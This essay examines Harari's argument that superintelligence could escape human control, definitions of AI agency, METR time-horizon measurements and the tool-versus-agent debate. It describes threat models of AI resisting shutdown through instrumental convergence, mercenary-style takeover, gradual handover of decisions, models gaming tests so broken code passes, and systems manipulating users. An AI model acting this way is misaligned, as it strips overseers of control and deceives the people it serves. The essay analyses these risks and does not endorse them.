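# Superintelligence as an autonomous agent, and whether humans could keep it under control

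## The argument that superintelligence would escape human control

Superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but many leading AI companies say they are trying to build one. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that people might be unable to control such a system. Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is one of the most widely read people making the argument now. His book *Nexus* (2024) presents AI as the latest episode in the history of how societies handle information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists "loss-of-control risk assessment" among the priorities for safety research.

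Harari argues mostly through stories and comparisons. Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. AI is an agent, not a tool.
2. AI will produce ideas and decisions that humans cannot follow.
3. Humans cannot control what they cannot follow, or what is more intelligent than they are.
4. Humans may therefore lose control of AI, either because AI systems resist correction or because people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.
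5. Nations must therefore cooperate on AI, and institutions must be able to find and correct their own errors.

### Language models, agents and alignment

Most of the systems in this debate are built on language models. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Engineers set the numbers by running the program on an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly shifting them slightly so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training rewards answers that people prefer and solutions that pass tests, which turns the model into an assistant that can answer questions and write working code. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model works, so its makers cannot look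 up what it will do.

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an "AI agent" by running it in a loop with software tools. If a programmer asks the agent to fix a fault in a website, an ordinary program passes the request to the model with a list of available tools, such as opening files, running code and searching the web. The model produces a line of text that names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out that action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model's output indicates success or the system reaches a limit. The system chooses the steps toward the programmer's goal, so it fits a common definition of an agent as a system that selects its own actions in pursuit of a goal, with some independence from step-by-step human instruction. A tool, by contrast, is a device whose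 effects depend on its user's decisions. Philosophers and engineers disagree about where to draw the line between agents and tools.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligent systems as ones that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels at only one task. The statement is a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

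In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. More than a billion people use it. As recently as February, the International AI Safety Report found that agents could not yet act alone for long enough to make loss of control a real prospect, but that the length of time was growing fast, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect.

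Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to stop or redirect a system. A perfectly aligned system that nobody could switch off would be out of control but harmless as long as it stayed aligned, while a badly aligned system with a working off switch would still be under control. Harari's favourite example of damage already done is social media. Companies gave their ranking algorithms the task of increasing the time people spent on the site, and Harari argues that the algorithms ended up promoting hatred and fear because that was the easiest way to do it, though nobody had asked for that. How much of today's political division this explains is contested. The companies could have changed the ranking at any time, so the case is better evidence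 of misalignment than of lost control.

### Harari's version

In September 2023 Harari still called AI a tool, telling a London audience that it was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Fortune, 2023). A year later he told the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that "it is not a tool. It's an agent." His reason was still that people decide what to print on a press and where to drop a bomb, whereas an AI system can make such decisions itself. In July 2026, speaking to the journalist Antonio Jiménez Barca (2026) in *Yuval Noah Harari*, he defined a tool as "something in your hands that you have full control over" and an agent as "an entity that makes decisions".

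If tools are by definition under "full control", then anyone who agrees that AI is not a tool has already agreed that control over it is incomplete, before hearing any evidence. It is safer to base the argument's first step on decisions alone. Harari does not base it on consciousness. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said there was "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything" (transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He also answered the complaint that a language model is a glorified autocomplete by saying that people do not know where the next word in their own heads comes from either. That may be a fair answer to someone who says that a word-predictor cannot think, but it does little to show that one can act. The loop with software tools is better evidence of that.

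Harari's usual example of ideas beyond human understanding is finance. In December 2024 he warned Bruce Edwards of the International Monetary Fund's magazine that AI may create financial products too complicated for anyone to understand, and therefore to regulate. He described how this might happen in an August 2026 interview with *The Economist*, which appeared in Russian translation as ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026). Few people can follow the bond market even now, he said, because it involves so much data and difficult mathematics. AI handles both easily, so people will hand it more and more financial decisions, and AI systems will then build arrangements more complicated than any bond. In the next crash, a government might receive an instruction from an AI system that nobody can explain. At Davos he compared people in that position to horses, which can see coins change hands when they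 are sold but cannot understand what money is.

The one past example Harari offers only partly supports this forecast. AlphaGo, a program made by Google, beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016 by inventing what Harari calls a new way to play. Professionals then studied the program's games and learned from them, so humans can sometimes understand an idea that no human would have had.

The third step makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that people cannot fully anticipate what an AI will do. Harari told Gardels that if they can, "then it is not AI", and concluded that built-in safety mechanisms and regulations cannot be relied on to contain it. The second claim is about intelligence. In a conversation in London in October 2026, printed in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said, "There is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling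 a more intelligent one." He added that chickens do not control humans. The rule fails between people, since employers direct cleverer employees every day. Harari means a gap as wide as the one between species, but the evidence for that case comes from animals, which did not design the more intelligent species they fail to control.

Harari illustrates both active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems act to avoid or defeat human correction. His example is the half-legendary story of Vortigern, the king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won his war, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it. In passive loss of control, humans hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them or take them back. In Harari's account, banks, hospitals, schools and armies take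 on AI systems one decision at a time, until switching off the systems would mean switching off the institutions too. "It's the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators, that will be calling the shots," he told Gardels. He thinks the companies' promise to pull the plug would work only for a malfunction in one place, and asks how anyone would have pulled the plug on the Industrial Revolution.

Harari states his practical conclusion most briefly in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a bookseller's website. He writes that learner drivers find out about the brakes before the accelerator, but that people are doing the reverse with AI. "Humanity has the wisdom to handle AI," he writes, "but only if we cooperate." Besides cooperation between nations, he recommends self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections, courts and a free press, by which a society finds and repairs its own mistakes.

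In the *Economist* interview, Harari accepted that AI would take over within ten years if the race continued unchanged, but he called talk of inevitability irresponsible, particularly from people who run AI companies and say they can do nothing about it. He said that in 2026 humans were still in control and could decide what to do next. His dates have shifted. In 2024 he expected AI's equivalent of a Tyrannosaurus in 2040 or 2050, but by October 2026 he was saying that nobody has any idea how much time remains. His view of AI's benefits has been steadier. In March 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, he and his co-writers allowed that AI might help to defeat cancer but warned that its mastery of language let it "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization". In October 2026 he told the journalist Maria Ressa that he did not want AI development stopped, but that people should use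 existing systems in medicine and transport and should not race to superintelligence.

### Earlier versions

Nearly every step of the argument predates *Nexus*. In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

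Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, addressed that proviso in 1993. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confining it would not work for long, because a mind running far faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think of advice that would also set it free.

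The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect trouble, which both had left out. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. He added the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would all find resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference useful. For example, a machine built to prove theorems would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it could not prove theorems while switched off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell traced the danger to the standard way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to accept correction.

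Harari's account of resistance is weaker than these. At Davos he appealed to evolution, in which "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", and said that AI agents had shown they could acquire the will to survive. But language models did not evolve by competing to survive, and the comparison doesn't explain why one would want to go on existing. Bostrom's argument doesn't require that desire, only a goal that shutdown would frustrate, so it better supports the active route to loss of control.

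### What a historian adds

Harari's own contribution concerns the passive route and starts from his view of information. In *Book excerpt*, a passage from *Nexus* that CBS News published, he argues that most information doesn't represent anything and that its main function is to connect people. A scripture, a currency or a tax register lets millions of strangers act together whether or not it is accurate. He uses "the naive view" for the common assumption that information exists to represent reality, so that more of it brings a society closer to the truth. *Nexus* follows information networks from the Stone Age through the making of the Bible, the witch-hunts and Stalinism. A reviewer in Australian Book Review found that it reworks ideas from Harari's earlier books, including *Homo Deus* (2015), and considered the history of information networks the new part.

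That history changes what an AI system would need in order to gain power. In the older literature, a superintelligence typically gains power through superior technology or strategy. Harari asks his readers to picture the best corporate lawyer in the United States alone in the savannah, weaker than any lion. Inside the legal system, the same person has more power than all the lions together, because they know how to use that system. AI systems likewise would not need a robot army, because people are already placing them inside banks, armies and media companies. For the same reason, he urged the leaders at Davos to decide whether the law should treat AI systems as legal persons, able to own property and sue. Corporations have that status in many countries, as do rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but humans have always made decisions on their behalf, whereas an AI system could make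 its own.

Historians can also use the past to challenge Harari's warning. He takes the lesson "never summon powers you cannot control" from Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice. Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, answers that humanity has a long record of setting powerful forces in motion with unintended results. Societies lived through most of those, though often with heavy losses. Whether that record is reassuring depends on whether superintelligence would be an autonomous agent, since steam engines and printing presses did not choose what to do next.

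### Where the argument can break

Some of the five steps could be true while others are false. AI systems could be full agents and still explain themselves well enough for people to check their work. They could also do things nobody understands and remain under control, just as a patient can stop taking a drug without knowing how it works. Passive loss of control does not require an agent. If a government let a fixed formula set every welfare payment and dismissed the staff who knew another way to do it, it would have lost control of the payments with no intelligent system involved. So showing that AI is only a tool, or that superintelligence is a century away, answers the story about mercenaries but not the one about bureaucrats.

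The remedy can also fail on its own, since cooperation might be useless if one country refuses to take part, even when the chance of losing control is large. Cooperation might also be wise when that chance is small. The third step is in tension with the fifth. If a less intelligent party can never control a more intelligent one, then courts and parliaments staffed by humans could not correct a superintelligence, and the only safe policy is not to build it. Harari's advice to use existing AI and stay out of the race fits that reading. But InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the *Economist* interview, says he thinks what matters is whether people let AI's intellectual lead turn into political and social control. This implies that people could live beside a more intelligent machine and still govern, in which case the rule about chickens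 would have to be a tendency with exceptions.

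## What makes an AI system an agent rather than a tool

The story of the mercenaries applies to AI only if AI systems pursue goals in some sense that printing presses do not. Tools often hurt their users, but nobody has to outwit a tool. So the active route to loss of control depends on what "agent" means and which systems qualify as agents.

### Harari's two marks

For Harari, an agent makes decisions and creates new ideas by itself. As examples of such decisions, he told Gardels about AI systems that decide who gets a bank loan, who gets a job at a company, and who gets into a university and what grades they receive.

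The loan example shows that "decide" can mean more than one thing. Banks scored applicants by formula long before anyone called it AI. A clerk gave points for a steady job and for owning a house, added them up and refused anyone below a cut-off. If the bank puts that formula on a computer, no person looks at the application, so in one sense the computer decides. But the bank chose the points and the cut-off, and it can work out beforehand what any applicant will get. Unpredictability wouldn't be enough to make the computer an agent, since nobody can predict a lottery machine's result and it is plainly not an agent. Harari needs a stronger sense of "decide", in which a system picks one option over another to bring something about, because a system that doesn't do this has no reason to resist anybody.

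Novelty is a worse guide to whether a system is an agent. Natural selection produced the eye, and a program that strings random notes together will sometimes produce a new tune, but neither is an agent. A night watchman is an agent even if he never has a new idea.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more useful criterion, which he set out most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics, which is always possible in principle but usually hopeless in practice. The second is to work from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent. This means working out what it ought to believe, given its situation,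 and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. In his view, a thing has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and well, and there is no further fact to discover about what goes on inside.

Nobody can predict a chess engine's next move by reading its code, but a strong player often can by assuming that it wants to win and asking which move is best. By contrast, saying that a knife wants to lie still until someone picks it up predicts nothing we didn't already know. Dennett was willing to credit a thermostat with a few crude beliefs about the temperature of a room, and he saw no sharp line between thermostats and people.

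One objection is that the usefulness of describing a system as wanting things depends on who is predicting its behavior. An engineer who could trace every step of a chess engine would not need to talk about what it wants. Dennett answered that this engineer would still miss a real pattern, because many different programs would find the same winning move.

In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues tried to make the idea exact by proposing that a system is an agent if naming an objective allows a much shorter description of its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raised two objections. If a system only ever makes one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has the shortest possible description, so naming an objective cannot shorten it. The definition could also count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, because it behaves exactly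 as if it were trying to stop the water.

### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if it learned that its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

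Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the side it did not choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse learns this over many trials, the two figures swap and the mouse heads left. It would also head left if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice made it slip three times in four, because aiming left would then be the best way to end up on the right.

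The experimenter can turn this into a procedure for finding agents. She changes the rule governing each part of the mouse's world, one at a time, and watches whether any other rule changes in response. If the mouse's rule for choosing a direction changes, that choice is a decision. To find the goal of the decision, she removes causal links. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means. The cheese is not a means to anything else, so it is the goal. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies agents, their decisions and their goals. The assumptions include that agents always choose the best option open to them and that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a helpful robot both serve the person's wishes, which breaks the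 second assumption, the procedure wrongly finds only one agent.

This test treats the thermostat differently than Dennett did. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat fails the test by itself. It passes when considered together with the process that produced it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues said the same of most systems trained by trial and error. The training process adapts to the effects of the system's actions, but engineers usually freeze the numbers inside the program when training ends, so the finished system keeps acting as it learned to even if its actions start to have different effects.

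Engineers could use this causal test to check Harari's complaint about social media. Some researchers had hoped to stop recommendation systems from nudging people toward extreme opinions by having the systems maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. An earlier analysis found this design safe, but Kenton and colleagues pointed out that its safety depends on how the model of the user is built. If engineers build it from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to what they see will change the predictions, and so change what the system recommends. By the causal test, such a system is trying to influence opinions, although nobody asked it to.

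One weakness of the test, which its inventors acknowledged, is that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. A cutler who learned that customers had started to eat with their hands would make fewer knives, so the knife and the cutler together pass the test, just as the thermostat does with its designers. Almost any manufactured thing is part of an agent if the modeller draws the boundary widely enough. Asking where the adapting happens is more informative. A regulator can talk to a bank's staff if they are the ones adapting, but a running program may finish adapting before anyone at the bank hears about it.

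### Scales instead of a line

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind gave up on a single line. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science. The broadest comes from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom an agent is anything that senses its environment and acts on it. This would admit the thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found four properties running through the literature and gave each a scale from 0 to 5:

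- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction. At level 1 the system can do a single task by itself, at level 3 it does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight at all. The scale is adapted from one for self-driving cars.
- **Efficacy** combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. Complete control over a simulated world scores the same as slight control over the physical one.
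- **Goal complexity** runs from one goal pursued directly, through goals that the system must break into parts and balance against each other, to a system that sets goals of its own without limit.
- **Generality** runs from one task, such as a single game, to everything a human mind can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have anything like human mental states. They scored four systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, in that order. AlphaGo got 3, 1, 2 and 1. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of late 2022, got 2, 2, 3 and 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that could operate a computer, got 3, 3, 4 and 3. A Waymo driverless taxi got 4, 4, 4 and 2, making it the most autonomous and most consequential of the four, though it can only drive.

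A profile like this is more useful to a regulator than a yes or a no. The numbers are still judgements, and some look odd. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on goal complexity because it could respond sensibly to complicated requests, but that is not obviously the same as pursuing a complicated goal. The autonomy scale has the same problem as Harari's definition of a tool. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as freedom from outside direction, so a system at level 5 is beyond its owner's control by definition, as they note. The scale can therefore describe a loss of control that has already happened, but predicting one requires the other three scales.

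### Seven cases

The table applies each account to the same seven things. It uses AlphaGo's scores for the chess engine, and those of ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the two uses of a language model. The rest is extrapolation.

| Case | Harari's marks | Intentional stance | Causal test | Four scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | Neither | Predicts nothing new | Fails | Zero on all four |
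| Thermostat | Decides, in a thin sense | Works, but hardly needed | Fails without its designers | Near the bottom |
| Chess engine | Both, within chess | Works very well | Passes if it searches ahead using rules that someone can change | 3, 1, 2, 1 |
| Loan-scoring program | Decides; no new ideas | Adds little to knowing the formula | Fails without the bank | Low, except for its effect on people's lives |
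| Language model answering one question | New ideas; unclear whether it decides | Often works | Passes when the question describes the effects | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Same model working for a day with software tools | Both | Hard to do without | Passes | At least 3, 3, 4, 3 |
| Corporation | Both, through its staff | Works well | Passes | High on all four |

Harari's favourite example is loan scoring. A traditional loan-scoring program makes decisions that matter a great deal to people, but it is hardly an agent on any account except his. Handing loan decisions over to it may still be unwise, but the danger would be the passive kind, in which people stop checking.

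The chess engine is nearly the reverse. It pursues its goal harder and better than any human, but it is harmless because that goal is confined to a chessboard. It passes the causal test if it looks ahead through possible moves, because it will then play differently as soon as a programmer changes how the knight moves. An engine that has only memorised good replies fails, because it will play as before. The corporation passes every test even though it has no mind apart from those of the people in it, so agency does not require a single conscious self.

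The two rows for the language model describe the same file of numbers. When the model answers a single question, it gets no information about what its answer did. Unlike a program trained to play one game, whose numbers engineers have also frozen, it can still adapt to effects that someone describes. If a user tells it that the reader will see only the first ten words, it will put the main point first. In a loop with software tools, it can adapt without anyone describing the effects. If a command that used to save a file starts to delete it, the result appears in the text that the model reads before its next step, and it will usually try another command. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly observe that the same model can have a very different profile depending on the tools and surroundings that people give it. The question "Is AI an agent?" therefore has no general answer, because it depends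 on the whole system, including the loop, the tools and the permissions, and a developer can change the answer in an afternoon.

### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Some social scientists think the entire vocabulary is a mistake. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

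Farrell and colleagues start from how people coordinate in large numbers. Nobody can know everything that goes into making a loaf of bread, but the price sums it up well enough that nobody needs to. Prices are useful because they leave nearly everything out, as are censuses and election results. They argue that a large model works in a similar way, compressing an enormous amount of human writing and pictures into a form that people can use and rearrange. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and letter-writers. People see a character in the chatbot because stories have always passed on information through invented characters, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

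Humans and other animals, they argue, perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. In their view, large models only sample and generate text and images, without any conception of true and false, and making them bigger won't change this. They accept that someone may one day build an artificial system with the missing abilities. But in 2025 they thought that all such attempts were very far from succeeding, and that talk of superintelligent agents was drawing attention away from questions about who gains and who loses.

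Farrell and Shalizi make the point more sharply in a 2026 essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, where they write that it is "a category error" to see large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own. They also argue that although an optimisation process adjusts a model's numbers during training, the finished model does not optimise anything. Kenton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about frozen programs, but they were writing from inside the field that Farrell and Shalizi criticise.

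Much of this seems right as a description of a language model on its own, but it fits less well with the systems developers have since built around the models. An agent repairing a website reads an error message, guesses the cause, runs a test and drops the guess if the test fails. Within the limits of the software, it is acting on a changing environment and revising a model of that environment as evidence comes in. It also deals with truth and falsity in a practical way, since the test either passes or fails. The later stages of training also reward a model for solving problems, not for resembling what people have written, so the model contains more than a summary of human culture. The strongest item left on the list is the design of new goals.

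The comparison also proves less than it seems to, because it groups very different things. A library catalogue fails every test in the table. A market responds to everything but has no particular aim. A bureaucracy or a corporation can pursue an outcome for decades, adjusting as it goes, even when none of its employees would have chosen that outcome. Farrell is aware of this. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay from his newsletter Programmable Mutter, quotes Shalizi on the "implacable drive" of markets and bureaucracies to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. That is a fair reason to be careful with words, but such a drive can harm people whether or not it counts as a purpose. If AI is like a bureaucracy, Harari's warning about AI bureaucrats still largely holds, but the picture of a single machine that wakes up with plans of its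 own is less convincing.

### Borrowed purposes

Another objection is that the goals AI systems pursue belong to someone else, as a burglar alarm's purpose belongs to its owner. Two of the definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected differ on whether an agent needs goals of its own. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wrote in 1997 that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". In 1999, Michael Wooldridge required only that a computer system act autonomously to meet its "design objectives". A coding agent working on a programmer's request is an agent by Wooldridge's definition but probably not by Franklin and Graesser's.

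Dennett replied to this with a story. Suppose a man has himself frozen so that he can see the twenty-fifth century. He needs something to protect his capsule for four hundred years, so he builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and deal with the robots that other sleepers have built. He cannot foresee what it will meet, so he has to let it form its own plans. All its purposes come from him, yet after a century or two it might be making alliances and taking risks that he would never have approved, and calling its goals "borrowed" would not help him. Dennett added that people are in the robot's position, since natural selection built them to carry genes, yet they have purposes of their own.

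Even if one rejects the comparison with evolution, a developer passes on to an AI system whatever the training rewarded, which may not be what the developer wanted. If training rewards code that passes tests, a model may learn to make tests pass by any available means, including ones that leave the code broken. The objection that an AI system's purpose is borrowed does show that someone is responsible for the system, which matters for law and blame, but it doesn't show that the system will do what its owner wants.

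### Whether goal-directed behaviour is enough for danger

People who worry about loss of control usually answer both objections with the same argument. They say the risk comes from goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour best explained by a system adapting its actions to reach an outcome, whether or not the system is conscious and wherever its goal came from. Kenton and colleagues said they wanted a test of agency because a system that competently pursues a goal can do harm in conditions its designers did not expect, and may seek resources and its own preservation along the way. A heat-seeking missile, for example, feels nothing and gets its goal entirely from people, but it is still dangerous to the pilot it is chasing.

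The missile also lacks much of what the argument requires. It burns out in under a minute and can only chase heat. To escape control through instrumental convergence, a system must have a goal that resources and freedom from interference would serve, be able to recognise this, and keep the goal long enough to act on it. Each of these conditions is a matter of degree, so two replies to the worry remain open even after the objections about consciousness and borrowed purposes have failed.

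Today's AI systems might be too incoherent to carry out a long campaign against their owners. In their Knight Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) for the claim that language models tend to become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning, and that making them larger does not readily solve this. A system whose mistakes follow no consistent direction could still cause terrible accidents. If the finding held for the newest agents on long tasks, it would weaken the mercenary analogy more than any argument about the meaning of "agent" does. But it seems to conflict with the fact that AI systems can now finish much longer tasks than before.

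The other reply is that the evidence is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might lead to loss of control, including agency, which they broke down into autonomy, goal complexity and generality. They rated agency "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points toward it but comes from few studies or artificial settings, not that the chance is low. The review covers systems released up to mid-2025, so it badly understates what agents can do in December 2026.

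Some kinds of harm also don't require an AI system to have goals. Uuk and colleagues point out that people could lose control of a system that is merely unpredictable, but they don't examine that case or the gradual handover of decisions. The reply about goals therefore supports only the active route to losing control.

### How long AI systems work unaided

The standard measure of unaided work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. They succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results to find each system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, so a system with a ten-hour horizon may take only one hour to do a task that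 takes a person ten.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how quickly the longest horizon is growing. In January 2026 it was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would pass about 40. By early March the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already at about 12 hours, though METR had so few long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

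METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, so a year's progress fits that rate fairly well, even though the tasks have changed.

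The estimated doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal steps on the chart also may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all nearly equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent progress, which is all on longer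 tasks, more impressive than the early progress.

Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's own researchers handed to AI agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Agents fail about half of the few-hour tasks at OpenAI, even though METR finds that they succeed at half of the week-long ones. A likely reason is that test tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to tell whether the work is done, while real research tasks depend on much that nobody has written down.

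The term "unaided" also needs care. According to The Rundown AI, figures that OpenAI published in September showed that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had required a person to step in, and the charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A system that finishes a day's work after two corrections is less autonomous than one that finishes it alone, which matters for control even if an employer may not care.

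AI systems are weakest at tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents' share of nearly every stage of research at OpenAI grew between January and August, but that they seldom did high-level planning. People still choose what to investigate and the agents work out how to do it, which is level 4 on the scale of goal complexity. A level 5 system would also set its own goals.

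## Whether advanced AI could be kept a tool

If the danger comes from AI systems that pursue goals, developers could try building systems that only supply information and leave people to act on it. Researchers have argued over this idea for more than a decade, disagreeing about whether such a system would be as safe as it sounds and whether anyone would settle for one while a rival was selling agents.

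### Google Maps as a model

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case that advanced AI could be kept a tool in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to work out how to build a superintelligent agent with benign goals. The LessWrong forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument. He wrote that Google Maps is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, yet it has no reason to trick him. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore.

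Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays the action, its predicted results and the alternatives that scored well. Programmers can choose to display the results wherever they can separate the calculation from the action, which he thought was possible in nearly all existing software. He also distinguished his tool, which would have no wants to restrain, from the "oracle" of earlier writers, which he took to be a superintelligent agent locked in a box.

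He expected people to reply that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He wrote that the remedy in that case is security measures to stop that person. A theory of benign goals would not help, because anyone in that much of a hurry would not wait to apply it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the proposal sounds simple only when stated in English. He identified four parts that nobody knew how to build: working out what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding good plans and explaining them. Finding good plans is hard because there are far too many possible plans to score one by one. A computer can calculate where any series of turns will leave a Rubik's cube, yet researchers needed about thirty years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planning system's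 recommendations will therefore depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

An AI used as a tool would also have difficulty explaining its plans. When Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, picked a pawn move, the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Programmers might respond by scoring plans partly on how well the user understands them, but the system would then choose its words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the system replies that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which makes the prediction accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

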